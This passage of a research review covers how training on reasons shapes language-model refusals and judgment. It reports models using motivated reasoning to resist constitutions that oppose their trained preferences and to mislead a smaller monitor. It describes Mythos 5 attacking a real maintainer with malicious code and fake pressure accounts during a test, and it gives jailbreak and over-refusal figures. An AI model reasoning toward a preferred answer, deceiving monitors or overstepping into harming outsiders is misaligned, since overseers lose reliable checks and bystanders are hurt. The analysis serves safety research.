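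The researchers then tested the models on new prompts with a "constitution," a list of principles that called for the opposite behavior. As training went on, all five versions followed the constitution less. They also produced more motivated reasoning, which means playing up the arguments for a conclusion one already wants and playing down the rest. One model, given a constitution that called for the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward because the later one might not be needed in a year. Another model argued that a racist essay would help fight racism by making people angry and raising awareness.

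Models trained toward safety and models trained toward risk both defended their trained preference against principles that favored the opposite one, so the models probably hadn't just misunderstood one set of principles. The problem could therefore arise whenever a developer tries to correct a trained habit with an instruction, not only when requests are harmful.

Such reasoning can accurately record how the model reached its answer. Suppose training has made a model favor immediate rewards. As it writes, it easily comes up with points in favor of the immediate reward, and it mentions points against it only briefly or answers them weakly. It then bases its answer on what it has written, so deleting that reasoning might change the answer. But the trained preference determined which points the model raised and how much weight it gave them, so in that sense the reasons followed the conclusion.

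Reasoning text is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, but that process can itself be faulty, as it is in motivated reasoning. The editing tests can't rule out this fault. If removing a reason changes the answer, the reason mattered, but the model may have produced it only because it supported a choice that training had already made likely.

The main prompt made this result easier to find because it asked the model what it thought the right response was before taking it through the principles, so the model could easily end up defending its first answer. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried telling the models to follow the principles directly. The models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still fell during training, and motivated reasoning usually rose, though less smoothly.

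Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand and came within one point of the model's score on 46. This is good agreement, but both scored the reasoning with its conclusion included, and an argument for breaking a rule may look motivated just because of its conclusion.

The motivated reasoning also misled a monitor. Howe and Carroll had the original Llama model judge whether responses followed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when shown only the answer, but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. Gemini was misled much less often, with no more than 2 failures among about 60 examples in each test. But companies often use small, cheap models as monitors, and a small monitor misled by the reasoning won't pass the case on to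 a larger one.

These were small experiments on one model, with one training run per setting. Every training example conflicted with the later principles. Howe and Carroll doubt a leading developer would train that way, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples were bad. They also studied choices a model can make without reasoning, and suggest that harder problems might leave less room for motivated reasoning.

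### Recognizing harm and acting anyway

A more capable model showed a similar gap between judgment and action in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes the case. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

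Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full report on the investigation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They used a simulation to replay the moment before the attack, editing the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run.

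Järviniemi and colleagues see this as probable motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported this claim. For instance, the model took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about separate incidents, finding that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

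But across the models that attacked in these replays, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered the question that the researchers asked it directly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to test this.

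An explicit instruction had more effect than the evidence. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, the model did not attack in 22 of 25 runs. The 16 additions had already given it good reasons not to attack, and it could state them when asked, but it hadn't acted on them.

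## What changes inside the model

A model's written reasons may not match what it does, so some researchers examine its internal activity to see what training changed. As a language model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes averaging these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtracting one average from the other to get a "refusal direction." Removing this direction from the activity of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

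Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce a refusal, which a refusal direction doesn't show. They run the model on a harmful request and a harmless one, then repeat the harmful run with the activity of one layer or component copied from the harmless run. If the model is now less likely to refuse, that part helped cause the refusal.

Suppose the first token of a refusal scores 4 points above the first token of a compliant answer on the harmful request, and 4 points below it on the harmless one. If copying one layer's activity from the harmless request to the harmful one brings the gap to zero, the patch has moved the model halfway, and the layer's effect is 0.5. An effect of 1 would mean the patch switched the behavior completely. A negative effect means the patch made refusal more likely, so the layer's original activity was suppressing refusal.

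### Three ways to train a refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used both techniques to compare three ways of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Plain SFT used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones. Reasoning-augmented SFT used the same data with reasoning before each answer. The third method, ORPO, is a form of preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. ORPO added no reasoning but used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so only the two SFT versions are closely matched.

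Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) created the reasoning in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* by showing GPT-4o each request with its finished answer and asking it to explain how the answer was derived. GPT-4o therefore wrote these rationales to fit decisions already made, though they can still be good reasons.

In all three models, the refusal directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented SFT. In Qwen, the direction's strength peaked in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT.

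Format could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write a chain of thought before answering, and a model about to start thinking is probably in a different state from one about to refuse. But the Llama model often skipped the chain of thought on plainly harmful requests, and its refusal direction was still distinct.

Activation patching also revealed differences in which components mattered most. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs process the information at each token.

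| Model | Plain SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head that holds refusal back (−0.33) | One MLP that promotes refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar effects across all components | Uneven, mostly MLPs (−0.44 to +0.25) | Similar effects across all components |
| Qwen | MLPs that promote refusal | MLPs, one of which holds refusal back (−0.36) | MLPs that promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

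MLPs played the dominant role in all three models after training with reasoning. They also did in Qwen after the other two kinds of training, and in Llama after ORPO, so a dominant role for MLPs isn't a sign that a model has learned reasons. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, it switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

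### Effects on attacks and general ability

The researchers tested the models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 from StrongREJECT and 250 harmless questions from XSTest.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak, attack success | StrongREJECT, attack success | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base model | 56% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama, plain SFT | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Llama, reasoning-augmented SFT | 45% | 7% | 43% |
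| Llama, ORPO | 22% | 1% | 34% |
| Gemma, base model | 59% | 72% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, plain SFT | 44% | 31% | 36% |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT | 39% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3% | 0% | 32% |
| Qwen, base model | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen, plain SFT | 35% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen, reasoning-augmented SFT | 37% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 19% | 4% | 32% |

Compared with plain SFT, adding reasoning made Llama and Gemma much safer on StrongREJECT and reduced false refusals in all three models. It made little difference on WildJailbreak, the out-of-distribution test, where ORPO did far better without any reasons. ORPO had the advantage of learning from examples of bad replies, but its result is still some evidence against the idea that a model needs reasons to resist unfamiliar attacks.

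The false refusal figures come from searching responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot," so a model that had learned to refuse in different words could appear to refuse less often than it does.

Success rates also depended on the kind of attack. After plain SFT, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time against Llama, and prompts built around the phrase "happy to help" succeeded 57% of the time. Reasoning lowered the rates for such attacks to 10–17%. On Gemma, they fell from 50–60% to about 20% or less. Qwen was less vulnerable to changes of framing but more vulnerable to encoded requests. Even after ORPO, 18% of requests with the vowels removed succeeded.

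Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention heads respond strongly to wording, which would explain why plain SFT left Llama and Gemma vulnerable to reframed requests. This is plausible, but they used only 60 prompts for each kind of attack. The 18% figure represents 11 successes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. They call these results preliminary.

It's hard to say how much the training reduced general ability, because the paper doesn't report the base models' scores on its 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemma scored 53% or 54% after plain SFT and 41% to 43% after training with reasoning. Llama scored 36% after plain SFT and 32% with reasoning, while Qwen improved from 56% to 59% with plain SFT to 65% with reasoning. But the Qwen model trained with ORPO scored 50% in one baseline run and 57% in another, so only Gemma's drop is clearly larger than the variation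 between runs.

The researchers also added the refusal direction to the models' activity during WildJailbreak attacks. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding it at the layers where it was naturally strong lowered attack success from 36% to 17%, with almost no change in general ability. Adding it at the later layers that most directly caused refusals lowered attack success only from 38% to 33%. A stronger early signal may influence the reasoning the model then writes. But similar interventions barely affected the Qwen model trained with reasoning. Each result comes from a single run on 250 prompts.

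### A new disposition over an old one

These comparisons don't show how much of the original model survives the training. Pathmanathan and Huang looked for traces of it in student models trained by deliberative alignment on a teacher model's reasoning. They used seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion. The table shows how often jailbreak prompts shared online succeeded against three of the students.

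| Teacher | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 21% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 34% | 22% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 40% | 19% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 32% | 31% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 34% | 25% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 31% | 37% | 15% |
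| QwQ 32B | 36% | 27% | 45% |

The smallest teacher produced the safest Gemma student, and the largest made the Llama student considerably less safe than before. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training requests, but that safety evidently didn't pass to every student. Small teachers had a drawback in math, where the Qwen student solved 44% of a set of grade-school problems after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 84% after learning from the 70-billion-parameter one.

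The students were also inconsistent. In many cases where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. For example, one Qwen student had learned to consult policies, but this didn't determine whether it complied. The researchers asked it, as part of a science fiction story, how a mad scientist might make a virus deadlier. In one answer, it refused because the request broke safety policies. In another, it considered the harassment policy, decided that the changes were fictional and harmless, and complied.

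To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang gave each finished prompt and response to both the trained student and the same student before this training. They then compared the two models' activity at the last token, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*h*<sub>new</sub> · *h*<sub>old</sub>) / (‖*h*<sub>new</sub>‖ ‖*h*<sub>old</sub>‖)

Here *h*<sub>new</sub> and *h*<sub>old</sub> are the lists of numbers at one layer of the trained student and the original student, respectively. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, meaning that the trained student's internal state was closer to the original's.

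When the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one with the lowest similarity at layer 12, successful attacks fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. Choosing an answer at random changed the rate by less than 3%. The method still worked after RL, though it somewhat reduced performance in math and general knowledge. It had almost no effect on models given ordinary instruction training, so the pattern seems to be specific to training on safety reasoning.

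The training seems to have added a new disposition without removing the old one, so that either can determine a given answer. This would explain why the same student sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. It also fits *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports that ordinary post-training changes the refusal direction but largely preserves the base model's representations of knowledge. Pathmanathan and Huang trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have left more of the old behavior in place than training the full model would have.

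However, the similarity could depend more on the text of a response than on what produced it. The training data contained safe responses, so training may have changed how the student represents safe text and left its representation of unsafe text mostly unchanged. Researchers could check this by giving both versions of the student unsafe responses written by an unrelated model. If the similarity was just as high for those responses, the original similarity would be weak evidence that the old disposition had produced the student's own unsafe answers.

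### Whether the model holds the stated reason

A distinct refusal mechanism shows that training on reasons changed how a model refuses, but not that the content of the reasons caused the change. The shuffled rationales proposed earlier would be a good control here too. If a model trained on reasons taken from other requests developed the same refusal direction, the direction would reflect the format of the training data more than the content of the reasons.

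A new direction may also reflect style more than judgment. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions but share a large common component. Adding different directions led to similar refusal rates and mainly changed how the model expressed its refusals, which training on explanations would also be expected to change.

The change could begin outside the refusal mechanism. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that in two chat models, a direction for a compliant persona controls whether the model refuses. Training on good rationales might therefore make a model safer by changing the character it plays, without making any particular refusal depend on the reason given for it.

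Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that reasoning data can teach a general habit of checking for harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary requests, without a set of harmful ones. Attacks then succeeded 34% of the time on average when the training replies were plain answers, and 16% when the replies included reasoning before the answer. In their dataset, the reasoning for an ordinary request begins by explaining why the request is safe, so the model may have learned to check whether each request is safe. The model's longer reasoning at run time could also account for some of the improvement.

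The final models also stayed safe when the prompt included a marker meant to make them skip the reasoning. This suggests that the training had changed more than the text the models write before answering. But these models had also gone through preference training that rewarded safe answers directly, so the reasons may not have caused the change.

Another test by the same researchers, on the internals of three ordinary chat models, comes closer to the evidence needed. They disabled the attention heads that best distinguished right from wrong answers to commonsense questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 41–51% to 24–33%, while the share of safe responses to harmful requests stayed at 97% or higher. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without real reasoning. That conclusion seems stronger than the result supports, because the heads used for commonsense questions may not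 be the ones a model would use to reason about harm. Repeating the test on two copies of a model, one trained on refusals with reasons and the other on refusals alone, would show whether training on reasons makes refusals depend more on those heads.

Even that wouldn't show whether the model relies on the reason it states. Nguyen and colleagues note that finding out what the chain of thought contributes would require intervening at its individual tokens. Sparse autoencoders could help, since they break internal activity into separate features that are easier to interpret. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes using them to find features that affect refusals in two chat models.

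Suppose a model refuses a fraud request after writing that the fraud would hurt people. Researchers could leave the text unchanged but suppress the model's feature for harm to people at the tokens that state this reason. If the model then became much less likely to refuse, and suppressing an unrelated feature did not have this effect, the refusal would depend on the meaning of the reason.

To test for a broader disposition, researchers could suppress the same feature when the model uses tools and writes no reason. If the disposition exists, this should weaken the model's refusals to hurt people but not its refusals on other grounds, such as copyright. They would also need to test copies trained on bare refusals and copies trained on shuffled rationales. If all the copies responded the same way, the link between harm and refusal probably came from something other than the reasons, such as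 the model's earlier training.
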